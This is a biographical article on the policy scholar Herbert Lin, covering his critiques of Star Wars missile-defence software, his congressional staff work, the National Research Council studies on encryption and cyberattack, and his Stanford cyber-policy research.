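# Herbert Lin's career: MIT physics, Congress, the National Research Council and Stanford

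## Physics at MIT, missile-defence software and Congress, to 1990

Herbert (Herb) Lin is an American physicist by training who has worked on defence and technology policy since the 1980s. He is a senior research scholar at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and a fellow of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a public policy research centre. According to his official Stanford biography, *Herbert Lin*, he worked from 1986 to 1990 for the US House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Defense Department and its budget. From 1990 to 2014 he directed studies at the National Research Council, through which the US National Academies carried out studies for government. He is chief scientist emeritus of the council's Computer Science and Telecommunications Board. He sat on President Obama's Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity in 2016, the Aspen Commission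 on Information Disorder in 2021, and the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from 2016 to 2025.

### A thesis on learning physics

Lin earned his doctorate in the MIT physics department with a 432-page thesis about students, *Problem solving in introductory physics: demons and difficulties* (1979). His supervisor was Philip Morrison, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War and later argued for nuclear arms control. MIT lists the degree as a Doctor of Science (Sc.D.), which it treats as equivalent to the Ph.D. given in some later profiles of Lin.

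The thesis dealt with the psychological difficulties that undergraduates meet when they learn physics. Almost forty years later, in 2018, Lin told Katherine Kornei, who profiled him for the American Physical Society, that he chose the topic because he wanted to understand what it meant to be a good teacher. He said he had not used graduate-level physics since his qualifying exam in the 1970s, but that it still shaped how he looked at everything. He credited it with his habit of stripping a problem down to its essence, which he said drives social scientists crazy because they like to keep a problem's full complexity. He dated his interest in computer security to high school, where he "was able to explore" it, though he did not say how, and he said he had never lost a hacker's mindset.

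Little is documented about Lin's career from 1979 to 1985. Stanford University lists no post for him before 1986. It credits him with publications in cognitive science, science education and biophysics but gives no dates, and some may be from this period. By 1985 he was publishing on a different subject through MIT's Center for International Studies.

### The software for "Star Wars"

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed "Star Wars". Its planners imagined satellites and ground stations that would detect a Soviet missile launch, track the missiles and their warheads, tell warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether the shot had worked. Computers would have to run the battle, because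 a Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States and people could do little in that time.

A Pentagon study team under James Fletcher concluded that this software would be harder to produce than any earlier program, civil or military. Most critics nevertheless focused on the lasers, particle beams and sensors. Time's *Computers: Star Wars and Software* called the software perhaps the biggest stumbling block and said critics had largely overlooked it until recently.

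Lin was among the first to press the point. In February 1985 he circulated a draft on ballistic missile defence (BMD) called "Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?". MIT's Center for International Studies then published a revised, 81-page version as *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985). He followed it with an article in *Technology Review* in July, and in December he reached a much larger public with *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* in *Scientific American*. According to that article's subtitle, reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible".

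Five years later, Reginald Adams, an Air Force captain at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined the dispute in his master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (1990). He drew on the *Scientific American* article in discussing each stage of software development, from the specification to the last repair.

The problems start with the specification, the written statement of what the program must do. "Shoot down Soviet missiles" would be a fairly simple instruction if all missiles were Soviet. But the designers must also say how the system should tell a Soviet missile from any other, and what it should do about a Soviet missile headed for a target in East Germany. They have to foresee each such case and decide on a response, but they will miss some, and the program will have no sensible instruction for those.

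Parts that work alone may fail when engineers join them and load them heavily. One example was the World Wide Military Command and Control System, a network that carried messages for American military and civilian authorities. It handled routine traffic well enough, but its performance dropped badly when operators connected additional regional centres during an exercise.

In September 1985, Lin made a related point online about a reliability calculation by Martin Moore, a software analyst who worked on military systems. Moore had assumed that the many platforms in a defence would fail independently. Lin objected that the failure of one platform makes the failure of others more likely. Moore agreed, and his new figures for 100 platforms appeared in *RISKS-1.10* (1985), an issue of RISKS Digest, an electronic newsletter on computer hazards. He calculated that if whatever disables one platform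 has a 70 percent chance of disabling any other, the chance that at least 30 platforms respond correctly is about 51 percent, and the chance that at least 35 do is about 15 percent. Moore added that he had no idea how common such linked failures would be.

Testing would normally expose faults of this kind, but a full test of a missile defence needs a nuclear attack. Engineers can test components and simulate battles, but both help less as a system grows larger and more interconnected. Moore objected to this part of the argument in RISKS Digest's *RISKS-1.2* (1985). He had written most of the central software for the Cape Canaveral system that destroys rockets when they stray towards populated areas. He wrote that nobody could test it fully without blowing up a rocket for the purpose, yet he judged its risk of failure acceptably low. This is a good counter-example to the claim that untestable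 software cannot be trusted, but it is weaker against Lin's case as a whole, because the crew at the Cape know which rocket they are launching and when, and the rocket is not designed to deceive them.

The last issue is repair. Debugging can account for almost 70 percent of a software project's lifetime cost, and errors in programs that respond to live events are hard to reproduce. A repair may also introduce a new error. Adams put the probability at 5 to 50 percent, attributing the range to "analysts" and citing page 50 of his "Ref. 4", which his reference list identifies as Lin's *Scientific American* article. Adams thus got the range from Lin, although the word "analysts" suggests that Lin was passing on other people's estimates.

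A small calculation gives a sense of what the range means. Suppose that each repair adds one new error with probability p, and otherwise adds none. An original error needs one repair. With probability p that repair leaves behind a new error, which needs a repair of its own, and so on. The average number of repairs for each original error is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

If 5 percent of repairs introduce a new error, removing each original error takes about 1.05 repairs on average, compared with 2 if the rate is 50 percent. The number of rounds differs more. In a program with 1,000 errors, a 5 percent rate leaves about 50 new errors after the first round of repairs, two or three after the second, and on average fewer than one after the third. At 50 percent, it takes ten rounds to bring the average below one.

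In both cases the process ends, so careless repairs alone would only make the software later and more expensive. The outlook is worse than the formula suggests for two reasons. First, programmers can repair only the errors they find, and the errors that matter most in a missile defence might appear only in battle. Second, p need not stay constant. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, observed in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988) that after enough changes to a complex program, each further change introduces more errors on average than it removes. Past that point the sum above grows without limit, and the only remedy is to rewrite the program.

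Lin ended the *Technology Review* article, in a passage Adams quotes, by asking how much trust the public should place in a system that no one person could understand and no one could test in operation. The record of other large programs suggested to him that the answer was "very little". He also replied to people who recalled how often experts had wrongly called things impossible, saying that calling something impossible does not make it possible.

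### Lin and Parnas

On 28 June 1985, about four months after Lin's draft began circulating, a better-known critic, David Parnas, resigned from the SDI office's panel on battle-management computing. Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of software for military aircraft, submitted eight short essays with his resignation and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

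Lin and Parnas agreed that nobody could test the system realistically or foresee everything it would have to handle. Parnas went further into the nature of software, arguing that engineers in older fields work mostly with things that behave continuously. In such systems, a small change in input makes a small change in output, so a design with some margin holds few surprises. A program, he argued, has an enormous number of separate states, so the mathematics of continuous behaviour does not apply to it. He also argued at length that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and mathematical proofs of correctness would not rescue the project. He concluded, more flatly than Lin, that the builders could never be confident they had succeeded.

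Parnas said that his conclusions did not rest on political or policy judgments, while Lin was more willing to argue about policy. Both wrote to *Science* about the panel's report, and the journal printed the letter by Parnas (1986), *Star Wars Software*, on 25 July. Two panel members, Cohen and Seitz, complained in *Star Wars Software: Response* that each critic was pursuing "his own crusade". They answered Lin's concern with deterrence as the primary goal of a defence by saying that the panel had no mandate to propose national policy.

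That reply doesn't address what the defence is for, which has to be settled before anyone can judge whether the software would be good enough. A defence meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete has to stop nearly every warhead the first time it is used, while one meant only to make Soviet planners doubt their chances can let some warheads through and still serve its purpose.

*Speaking as scientists*, a study of the debate, compares how physicists and computer professionals responded to Reagan's Star Wars plan. Physicists treated it as a matter of simple systems governed by fundamental physical laws, while computer professionals discussed complex systems and how people produce them. Lin had a doctorate in physics, but on this subject he argued like the computer professionals.

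### McCarthy's telephone network

John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the sharpest reply. His working notes of July 1985, *Computing for SDI*, name Parnas and Lin among the people he meant to answer. He later said he had written to three influential members of Congress at the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, a leading scientific defender of SDI.

In his letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. The Fletcher study had estimated that the program would need 6 to 10 million instructions. McCarthy wrote that AT&T had switched its telephone network to a program with 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI. That program, he said, had worked well from the start without ever being tested in "battle". He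 argued that programmers could do the same for missile defence by simulating battles more demanding than a real attack and by proving parts of the program correct mathematically, with a computer checking the proofs.

The telephone figure deserves some caution. In his notes, dated three days earlier, McCarthy had put the AT&T program at about the same length as the Fletcher estimate, some 10 million instructions. The figure in the letter is five times that, with no source cited. His general claim was also narrower than his tone suggested. He held that no principle of computer science rules out such a missile-defence program, but Lin's argument rested on experience with large projects rather than on any such principle. By September McCarthy himself was writing that the job would be "quite difficult".

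The Office of Technology Assessment examined the telephone comparison in 1988. It credited the idea to Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and did not present its answer as a reply to McCarthy. Its staff listed features that large, dependable computer systems tend to share, then applied the list to SDI, the telephone network and Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s.

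| Feature | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and rough use in practice | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understand well | Yes | Yes | No |
| A design that is simple | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
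| A development process under firm control | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Telephone engineers can measure and predict their traffic. If a new switching system malfunctions, they can reinstall the old one while they repair the new one, and a lost call does little harm. Even so, designers and maintainers of Bell Laboratories switching systems had told Congress that new equipment rarely performs reliably when it is first added to the network, and that newly installed software has about one error in every thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 50 million lines would begin with about 50,000 errors. The testimony is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's description of a program that simply worked when AT&T turned it on.

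His two substitutes for battle tests, simulation and proof, hold up a little better. The office agreed that simulation would give some confidence. But a simulator has to reproduce Soviet countermeasures that nobody in the United States has seen, and engineers would struggle to check its predictions against reality. On proof, the office relied on the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who had written that a proof can establish only that a program meets its specification, and that a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the work. Lin's example of the missile on its way to East Germany illustrates the same difficulty.

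The office concluded that no amount of peacetime testing could guarantee that the software would work, and that there was "a significant probability" of a catastrophic software failure in the system's first battle. This is close to Lin's position, but it is not wholly independent support for it, because Parnas sat on the study's advisory panel. So did Charles Seitz, who had co-written the reply to Lin in *Science*. The office also allowed, in SDI's favour, that political leaders might choose to trust a system that had passed all its peacetime tests, because its purpose was to deter an attack and Soviet leaders would find it just as hard to judge whether the software worked. The United States never built the system Reagan had described, so no battle or full deployment ever settled the argument.

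### The House Armed Services Committee

By late 1986 Lin was writing about arms control as well as software. He was moderating an online forum on weapons policy, and on 24 November Arms-Discussion Digest (1986) carried part of his draft paper on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in 1972, limited each side to 100 interceptors and forbade tests of other missiles "in an ABM mode". It did not define the long-range missiles that would be the targets in such a test, which left room for dispute.

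Lin proposed to draw the line using quantities that each side could observe for itself. A test would count if its target flew faster than about 3 kilometres a second, or higher than about 60 kilometres, at any point on its path. He suggested a brightness limit for lasers in space. He considered software a poor basis for a treaty. Whether an interceptor could stop a long-range missile could depend on its guidance program, and an inspector who had read the program could not be sure that no one would replace it later.

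The date of that issue helps show when Lin moved to Washington. Stanford University dates his committee service from 1986 to 1990. In a 2007 email, Lin wrote that he spent three years on the staff before joining the National Academies in 1990. In late November 1986 he was still writing from an MIT address and asking for comments by 15 December. A start at the very end of 1986 would fit all of this, though an email address is weak evidence of where he worked.

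Les Aspin, a Democrat from Wisconsin who later became President Clinton's first defence secretary, chaired the committee. Lin was a professional staff member and staff scientist, working on defence policy and arms control. GovInfo's *Committee on Armed Services (House)*, an index to the Congressional Record for 1988, lists hearings that year on SDI, the talks to reduce strategic weapons and the military's role in stopping drug smuggling. The entries give subjects and dates but don't name staff, so they do not establish what Lin contributed to any of the hearings.

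In 2007 Lin emailed Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. The two had once discussed the ethics of working inside the system. In the email, *Sooo good to see you in DC*, Lin recalled that in the late 1980s, with the war on drugs in full swing, Aspin was looking for ways to divert Star Wars research money to something more useful. Lin thought of a genetically engineered virus that would attack the coca plant, and was sure Aspin would have seized on it. He considered it for about ten seconds and said nothing, because such a project would have lent legitimacy to the Army's biological warfare work. Lin was writing some twenty years later about an idea he had kept to himself, so committee papers are unlikely to confirm the story.

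## Studies for the National Research Council, 1990 to 2014

In 1990 Lin left the House Armed Services Committee for the Computer Science and Telecommunications Board (CSTB), the National Research Council's unit for computing and communications policy. He is listed as study director or editor on many of the board's reports, but their conclusions are those of committees he did not belong to. How far the conclusions reflect his own views depends on how the council produced the reports.

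### How a consensus study works

A council study begins with a sponsor. In November 1993, for example, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to ask the council for a study of cryptography, and the Defense and Commerce departments paid for it. The council then appoints a committee of experts, looking for competence and a balance of views, and discusses members' financial interests with them. According to the preface to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the cryptography committee's 16 members met for a total of 23 days. They took testimony in open sessions and read nearly a hundred emails from the public.

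Outside experts review the draft. The front matter of a later study, Owens, Dam and Lin (2009), *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack*, sets out the rules. Reviewers comment in confidence, do not see the final draft, and do not have to endorse its conclusions. Coordinators then check that the committee has dealt with the comments. Eugene Volokh, a law professor and one of the coordinators, wrote on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that the job was to make sure the responses to reviewers actually answered their comments. The committee and the institution are responsible for the final text.

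The study director runs this process. Kenneth Dam, the law professor who chaired the cryptography committee, wrote that Lin arranged its briefings, drew up its agendas and turned members' thoughts into drafts and then into the report's text. The preface to the National Research Council's *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999), a study of military command systems, credits him with helping to assemble the committee and to find a consensus that did not weaken its criticisms. Ten years later, Dam and his co-chair William Owens praised Lin's gift for finding "just the right wording" on contentious points. Prefaces nearly always thank the staff, so the praise is weak evidence of Lin's skill, but these accounts do describe specific tasks he performed.

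Lin continued to give briefings after publication. In November 1996 an audience member at one of them, writing as Decius (1996), reported in *NRC crypto breifing* that someone had asked whether the council had discussed the government's failure to prosecute Phil Zimmermann, the author of a strong encryption program that had spread around the world.

Someone who chooses the briefings and writes the drafts can influence what a committee considers and how it words its conclusions. But Dam also wrote that a consensus always differs somewhat from what any one member would have written alone, and that must also be true of a staff member. The reports are therefore good evidence of what Lin worked on and knew about, but weaker evidence of his own opinion on any disputed point.

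### Titles, studies and colleagues

Lin probably became the board's chief scientist between 2007 and 2009, although some profiles give him that title from 1990. The National Research Council's reports list him as a senior staff officer in 1996 and a senior scientist in 1999. *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) still lists him as senior scientist, and the 2009 cyberattack report is the first of these to list him as chief scientist.

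His main studies covered a wide range of subjects:

- 1992: research and education in computer science, in Hartmanis and Lin's *Computing the future* (1992)
- 1996: national policy on cryptography
- 1999: military command, control, communications, computers and intelligence (C4I)
- 2001: the high-technology workforce, in *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy*
- 2002: protecting children from internet pornography, in *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*
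- 2007: privacy, in *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age*
- 2007: cybersecurity research, in *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace*
- 2009: health informatics, in *Computational Technology for Effective Health Care*
- 2009: American use of cyberattack

Congress set aside $900,000 for the 1999 study, a review of command systems across the armed services. The committee, under James McGroddy, formerly of IBM, had considerable freedom to set the scope and chose to examine security and the Defense Department's culture as well as technical standards. Route Fifty's *C4I heavy on vulnerability, thin on interoperability* (1999) reported the committee's main criticisms, that the department had done too little to protect these systems from attack and that the services' systems still did not work together.

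Lin worked with Dam as chair on both of the studies described below, 13 years apart. Lin's other co-editors included the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis in 1992 and Seymour Goodman on the 2007 cybersecurity report. Marjory Blumenthal directed the board during the 1996 and 1999 studies. Jon Eisenberg, who worked with Lin on the 1999 study, was its director by 2009.

Some committee members also served more than once. Peter Neumann, who ran the RISKS Digest newsletter in which Lin had debated missile-defence software, served on the 1996 and 2007 committees. Thomas Berson, a computer security specialist, and Carl O'Berry, a retired Air Force general, served on the 1999 and 2009 committees. Charles Seitz, who had accused Lin in *Science* of a "crusade", was on the board that oversaw Lin's work in 1996.

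### The dispute over encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In the early 1990s the most widely used method was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key.

Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but the government treated exported encryption as a munition. With some exceptions, such as banking, companies could export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) explains that most companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption Americans could buy.

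Law enforcement and intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read intercepted messages. In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered them the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of a copy of the key, and officials with legal authority could obtain both parts and decrypt a call. This arrangement is called key escrow, or key recovery in later versions. Industry objected strongly, above all to the government holding the keys, and in November 1993 Congress asked for the study.

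The committee had members from several sides of the dispute. They included Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications; Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general; and Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Thirteen of the 16 members obtained full security clearances and heard classified briefings.

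The clearances let the committee test a claim that defenders of government policy often made, that critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets. The cleared members concluded that the secrets mattered for particular decisions but not for the general direction of policy. They published no classified annex and recommended that Congress debate the subject in public.

### What the 1996 committee recommended

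The National Research Council committee unanimously held that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. A ban would raise free-speech problems and be largely unenforceable, because people could encrypt a message with their own software before passing it through an approved device. Police might find it hard even to prove that a file was encrypted, because compressed data can look much the same.

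The committee distinguished between escrow for stored files and escrow for messages in transit. A company that could lose the key to its own records has a reason to leave a copy with someone, and investigators can obtain that copy with a warrant. But a company seldom needs a spare key to a telephone call that has already ended. The committee therefore doubted that people would voluntarily adopt escrow for communications, and it expected the criminals with the most to hide to avoid it. Nobody had yet run such a system on a large scale. The committee advised the government to try escrow on its own communications and stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else.

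The committee also proposed other ways to help law enforcement. One was to encrypt mobile calls only between the handset and the ground station. This would keep people with radio receivers from listening in, but the telephone company could still carry out a lawful wiretap. It would also reduce demand for devices that encrypt calls from end to end. The committee wanted more money for technical research by police and intelligence agencies, and it asked Congress to consider making it a crime to use encrypted communications with the intent to commit a federal crime.

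The committee advised relaxing export controls progressively but not eliminating them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES products easily, and to sell stronger products to approved foreign customers who agreed to hand over decrypted text in response to a lawful request. It accepted that the intelligence agencies would lose some information as a result, but expected them to lose much of it anyway as encryption spread. It also feared that strict controls would only give the market to foreign suppliers.

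The choice of 56 bits looks worse now than it did then. One workstation had broken a 40-bit key in about a week. A 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possibilities, so the same machine would need about 1,250 years to try them all. But many machines can share the search, and 14,000 workstations of the same speed would finish in less than five weeks. The committee knew that computers were getting faster, and it said that DES would need a successor. Still, it predicted that DES would probably be good enough for most uses for another decade, because only very determined and well-funded organisations could keep up such attacks.

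In 1997 volunteers spent several months cracking a DES message with 14,000 computers connected through the internet. In a letter to Senator Orrin Hatch, Dam (1997) called the feat impressive but said it did not fundamentally change his view, because reading one message had taken so much effort. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that it could break DES for less than $250,000. This contradicted the prediction, made only two years earlier, that such attacks would be limited to foreign governments.

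### The government's response

Dam's committee released its findings at the National Press Club on 30 May 1996. The Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed them as a challenge to the administration in *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996). *Landmark Crypto Study Released* (1996), from Fight-Censorship Dispatch, noted that the committee had stopped short of asking for an end to export controls. At the launch, the privacy campaigner Marc Rotenberg told Dam that many issues remained open and asked what would happen with key escrow.

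The Clinton Administration responded six weeks later with its *Administration Statement on Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996). It agreed that export controls should be relaxed but not eliminated, and that escrow was promising but not fully tested. It rejected the proposal to free most 56-bit products from the controls, but was willing to give companies temporary relief if they committed to building key recovery. This was close to the aggressive promotion that the committee had advised against.

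The administration made a serious case that the police could not deal with encryption simply by buying faster computers. A wiretap is often most useful just before a crime, so investigators need to read messages almost at once, not days later, and each tap can produce thousands of them. In a 1997 letter, Dam questioned how common the problem was. His committee had not learned of a single court-ordered wiretap that encryption had defeated, and the director of the FBI had acknowledged that criminals still used it little. The threat could still become grave, but the committee had wanted evidence of the problem before the country built a costly system to solve it.

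Hatch's committee was then considering a bill from Senators McCain and Kerrey that promoted key recovery. Dam judged the bill mostly inconsistent with the 1996 recommendations and named Lin as the contact for more information.

Export policy moved towards the committee's position in stages and eventually became less restrictive than the committee had proposed. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they were developing key recovery. In September 1998 the administration dropped that condition, except for sales to seven countries it linked to terrorism. Rules issued in January 2000 allowed exports with keys of any length, with some exceptions, and did not require key recovery.

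It is hard to say how much of this was due to the report. Senator Conrad Burns, who sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, urged the White House to take the report's conclusions seriously. But the Congressional Research Service describes years of lobbying by software companies and privacy groups, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. The committee gave critics of the policy an argument that former senior officials endorsed, but market pressure might have led to the same change without it.

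### Cyberattack as an instrument of American policy

By 2006 much had been written about defending American computers, but very little about the United States attacking other people's. That July the Committee on Offensive Information Warfare met for the first time, with Lin as study director. Dam and Owens, a retired admiral, co-chaired it. The MacArthur Foundation and Microsoft paid for most of the study, and the council added some money. The members included the physicist Richard Garwin, the law professor Jack Goldsmith and William Studeman, a former director of the NSA.

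Owens and colleagues distinguished cyberattack from cyberexploitation. An attack damages or disrupts an adversary's computers or networks, while exploitation penetrates them to gather intelligence. The techniques overlap heavily. Both require a weakness in the system, a way to reach it, and a program to run once inside. They differ mainly in what that program does. A victim who finds an unknown program may be unable to tell whether it is there to copy files or destroy them, and the same access can be used for both.

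The distinction matters in law because international law does not generally forbid spying but does restrict the use of force. The United Nations Charter governs when a state may resort to force, and the law of armed conflict governs how it may fight. Both were written with bombs and troops in mind, so the committee judged a cyberattack by its effects rather than the means used. If it had the same effects as a bombing raid, the law should treat it the same way. An attack that shut down a country's power grid could thus count as an armed attack and give the victim a right to defend itself, even if nobody died immediately.

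Once a war has begun, commanders have to aim at military targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. These rules can apply to attacks on computers, but they are harder to follow. A military system may share a network with a hospital, and the indirect effects of an attack can be larger than the direct ones and much harder to predict. The committee considered the existing law a reasonable starting point. It found the law weakest on attackers who do not belong to a state, and on attacks that cause serious disruption but little physical damage.

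The committee complained that secrecy had held back public understanding of all this. Owens and Dam compared the situation to the nuclear debate 50 years earlier, when officials discussed policy in private until the strategist Herman Kahn wrote openly about what fighting a nuclear war might mean. They hoped their study would have a similar effect and considered education its most important function.

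The 1996 committee had made much the same complaint about cryptography, but it had a stronger basis for dismissing the secrets as unnecessary, since most of its members had been briefed on them. The 2009 committee received no classified information. It argued that a general study did not need most of the sensitive information because it concerned specifics, such as a particular weakness in a foreign system or American interest in a certain technique. This is plausible for the law and the technology, but less convincing for how well the government managed its cyberattacks, which outsiders could not observe.

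The committee nevertheless found the policy and legal framework undeveloped and uncertain, and the government poorly organised to acquire these capabilities and to decide when to use them. It did not think the United States could expect lasting dominance in cyberspace, and it saw limited value in trying to deter attacks by threatening to respond in kind. Its recommendations included a broad national debate and clearer arrangements for decisions and oversight.

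Volokh recommended the report to his readers, but he was not a detached judge because he had helped coordinate its review. The government stayed cautious in its public statements. According to Owens and Dam, the White House's May 2009 review of cybersecurity policy contained essentially nothing on offence. On 23 June, Robert Gates, the defence secretary, ordered the creation of US Cyber Command to run military operations in cyberspace. The order made the committee's questions more pressing, but there is no sign that the study prompted it.

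Lin next took up deterrence. The strategist Thomas Schelling had briefed the 2009 committee on how deterrence theory might apply to cyberattack. A threat to retaliate is credible only if the defender can identify the attacker, and a skilled intruder can route an attack through computers in other countries. A profile of Lin on the website of the Federalist Society, an American legal organisation, credits him with a 2010 study of the problem, which the council published as *Proceedings of a Workshop on Deterring Cyberattacks*. Workshop papers represent the views of their individual authors, so the volume has less authority than a consensus report. Lin continued to work on conflict in cyberspace after he left for Stanford, where he could publish his own views under his own name.

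## Stanford and public commissions since 2015

In January 2015 Lin became CISAC's first senior research scholar for cyber policy and security and took up a fellowship at the Hoover Institution. Stanford had told him to "think big" when it recruited him, according to *Herb Lin*, a CISAC article from the following month. The university was expanding in the field, and in November 2014 it had announced a Cyber Initiative with $15 million from the Hewlett Foundation.

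Lin began working with Stanford before he moved there. In August 2014 he and Amy Zegart, a political scientist and co-director of CISAC, ran a three-day training camp on cybersecurity for about two dozen senior congressional staff. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Facebook's head of security, Joe Sullivan, took part. Many of the staff were working on laws that would affect such companies but said they had never had the chance to talk closely with the companies' executives.

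On 12 and 13 February 2015 the White House held a summit on cybersecurity and consumer protection at Stanford, where President Obama spoke. CISAC called Lin "instrumental" in arranging it but did not say what he did. Lin also helped organise a related workshop that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held at Stanford on 12 February, and he moderated a panel there on academic research that could protect consumers.

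He also announced several plans:

- a policy journal for research on cybersecurity
- undergraduate courses on the foreign policy and economics of cybersecurity, and on analysing its risks
- unofficial talks with other countries on cyber conflict, like those CISAC had long held with China and Russia on nuclear weapons
- a training camp for scholars of international relations, with colleagues at Columbia University and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences
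- closer links with Stanford's schools of law, medicine, business and engineering

The links across campus produced the clearest result, a yearly review of new technologies that Lin directs with the engineering school as a partner. The people behind that review have also run camps for congressional staff, according to the Hoover Institution. It is unclear whether the journal, the courses, the talks or the scholars' camp came about.

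Lin had already been writing for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, and he became a contributing editor that January. In *New Addition to Lawfare's Roster*, editor in chief Benjamin Wittes (2015) wrote that the National Research Council reports Lin coordinated had deeply influenced his own thinking. Lin also held an adjunct post at Columbia's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, which a NIST profile describes as "not in residence".

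### A research agenda for cyber policy

In *An Evolving Research Agenda in Cyber Policy and Security*, Lin set out what he thought the field should study. He called it a myth that the work requires a degree in computer science. He argued that popular science writing contains enough technical knowledge for many policy problems, if the reader applies it carefully. The same problems may also require knowledge of economics, psychology or law.

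Academics usually want a problem to be new, while policymakers want it to be relevant. Lin divided relevant problems into three categories:

- **Category A:** policymakers know about the problem and need a solution. Research here includes finding hidden weaknesses or perverse incentives in solutions that look obvious.
- **Category B:** policymakers do not yet see why the problem matters, so the researcher has to explain that first.
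- **Category C:** a solution already exists, but policymakers have forgotten or ignored it.

Lin was wary of borrowing ideas from nuclear strategy. The study of nuclear conflict suggests useful questions about cyber conflict, such as who was responsible for an attack, how much warning a government will get, how it can recover and who controls its forces. But the answers are very different. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, whereas the victim of a cyber operation may not know who carried it out or even whether it was an attack. Many states and private groups also have significant cyber capabilities.

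Lin developed one example at length, how a cyber conflict grows and ends. He thought most serious analysis had dealt only with how one begins. He defined escalation as a rise in a conflict's scope or intensity and stressed that it is interactive, because one side's actions set off the other's. For instance, a country might plant a program in a rival's power grid to gather intelligence. The rival finds it, fears a blackout and disables the computers that control the program. The first country treats this as an attack and retaliates, so the conflict grows even though neither government wanted it to.

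Lin listed four things that the parties need in order to stop, and conflict in cyberspace makes each of them harder:

- They need a reliable way to negotiate, but the conflict may have disrupted the electronic channels their leaders use.
- They need to understand the terms in the same way, but they may disagree about what counts as an "attack".
- Each side needs assurance that the other is keeping the agreement. Satellites can watch missile bases, but no comparable method can verify that cyber forces have stood down.
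- Each government needs control over everyone acting for it. "Patriotic hackers" who carry on by themselves can make it look as if their government has broken its word.

Timing is another difficulty. To Lin, American military doctrine seemed to favour using cyber operations early in a war. Their success depends on intelligence about the targets, which attackers have less time to gather once open fighting starts. But countries fighting only through computers may want to avoid using bombs and missiles, because that would cross an important threshold. A commander who moves early to keep an advantage may therefore make it harder for political leaders to keep the conflict limited. Lin offered these mainly as questions for research, including how the United States could deter escalation when it arguably has more to lose in cyberspace than its adversaries.

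### *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*

Lin and Zegart (2019) took up several of these questions with more than 20 contributors in *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*. The book grew out of a 2016 workshop they led with US Cyber Command. By then the two also co-directed Stanford's Cyber Policy Program. They thought scholars were giving far more attention to defending computers than to attacking them, although the government was relying more on attack.

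According to CISAC's *Scholars examine cyber warfare in new book*, the 16 chapters cover strategy, intelligence, escalation, deterrence and the role of private companies. The book appeared as American policy was becoming more aggressive. In September 2018 the White House had reportedly allowed the military to conduct operations below the level of a "use of force" without a lengthy approval process.

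Lin and Zegart accepted that readers might disagree with individual chapters, but argued that the book as a whole showed that researchers could make considerable progress without classified information and did not need an entirely new set of concepts. Many questions about cyber operations also arise in other military operations, although some of the answers differ. This extends the argument of Lin's research agenda from nuclear weapons to military force in general. The 2009 National Research Council committee had defended its own lack of classified information in much the same way.

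Lin's own chapter, on hacking a country's missile programme, is a good test of that claim. A saboteur can interfere with a missile at many points between its construction and its launch, but first needs access, for example by breaking into a network or by bribing or blackmailing a technician into inserting a USB drive. A precisely aimed operation also requires detailed knowledge of the missile and the facilities that make and launch it, which closed authoritarian states publish very little about.

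An outsider can work all this out from public sources, but can't easily establish whether the United States has the necessary access in a given country, or whether hacking caused the North Korean launch failures that some reports attributed to it. The book's claim therefore holds better for general strategy than for judging how well particular operations work. Cyber Command's involvement gave the authors contact with practitioners, but it also meant that the organisation they were studying had helped bring them together.

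### The 2016 cybersecurity commission

In April 2016 Lin became a member of the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, which President Obama had created two months earlier. At the National Research Council, he had drafted reports for committees he did not belong to. Defense Daily reported that the four party leaders in Congress each chose one of the commission's 12 members. Obama chose the other eight, and it is unclear who chose Lin.

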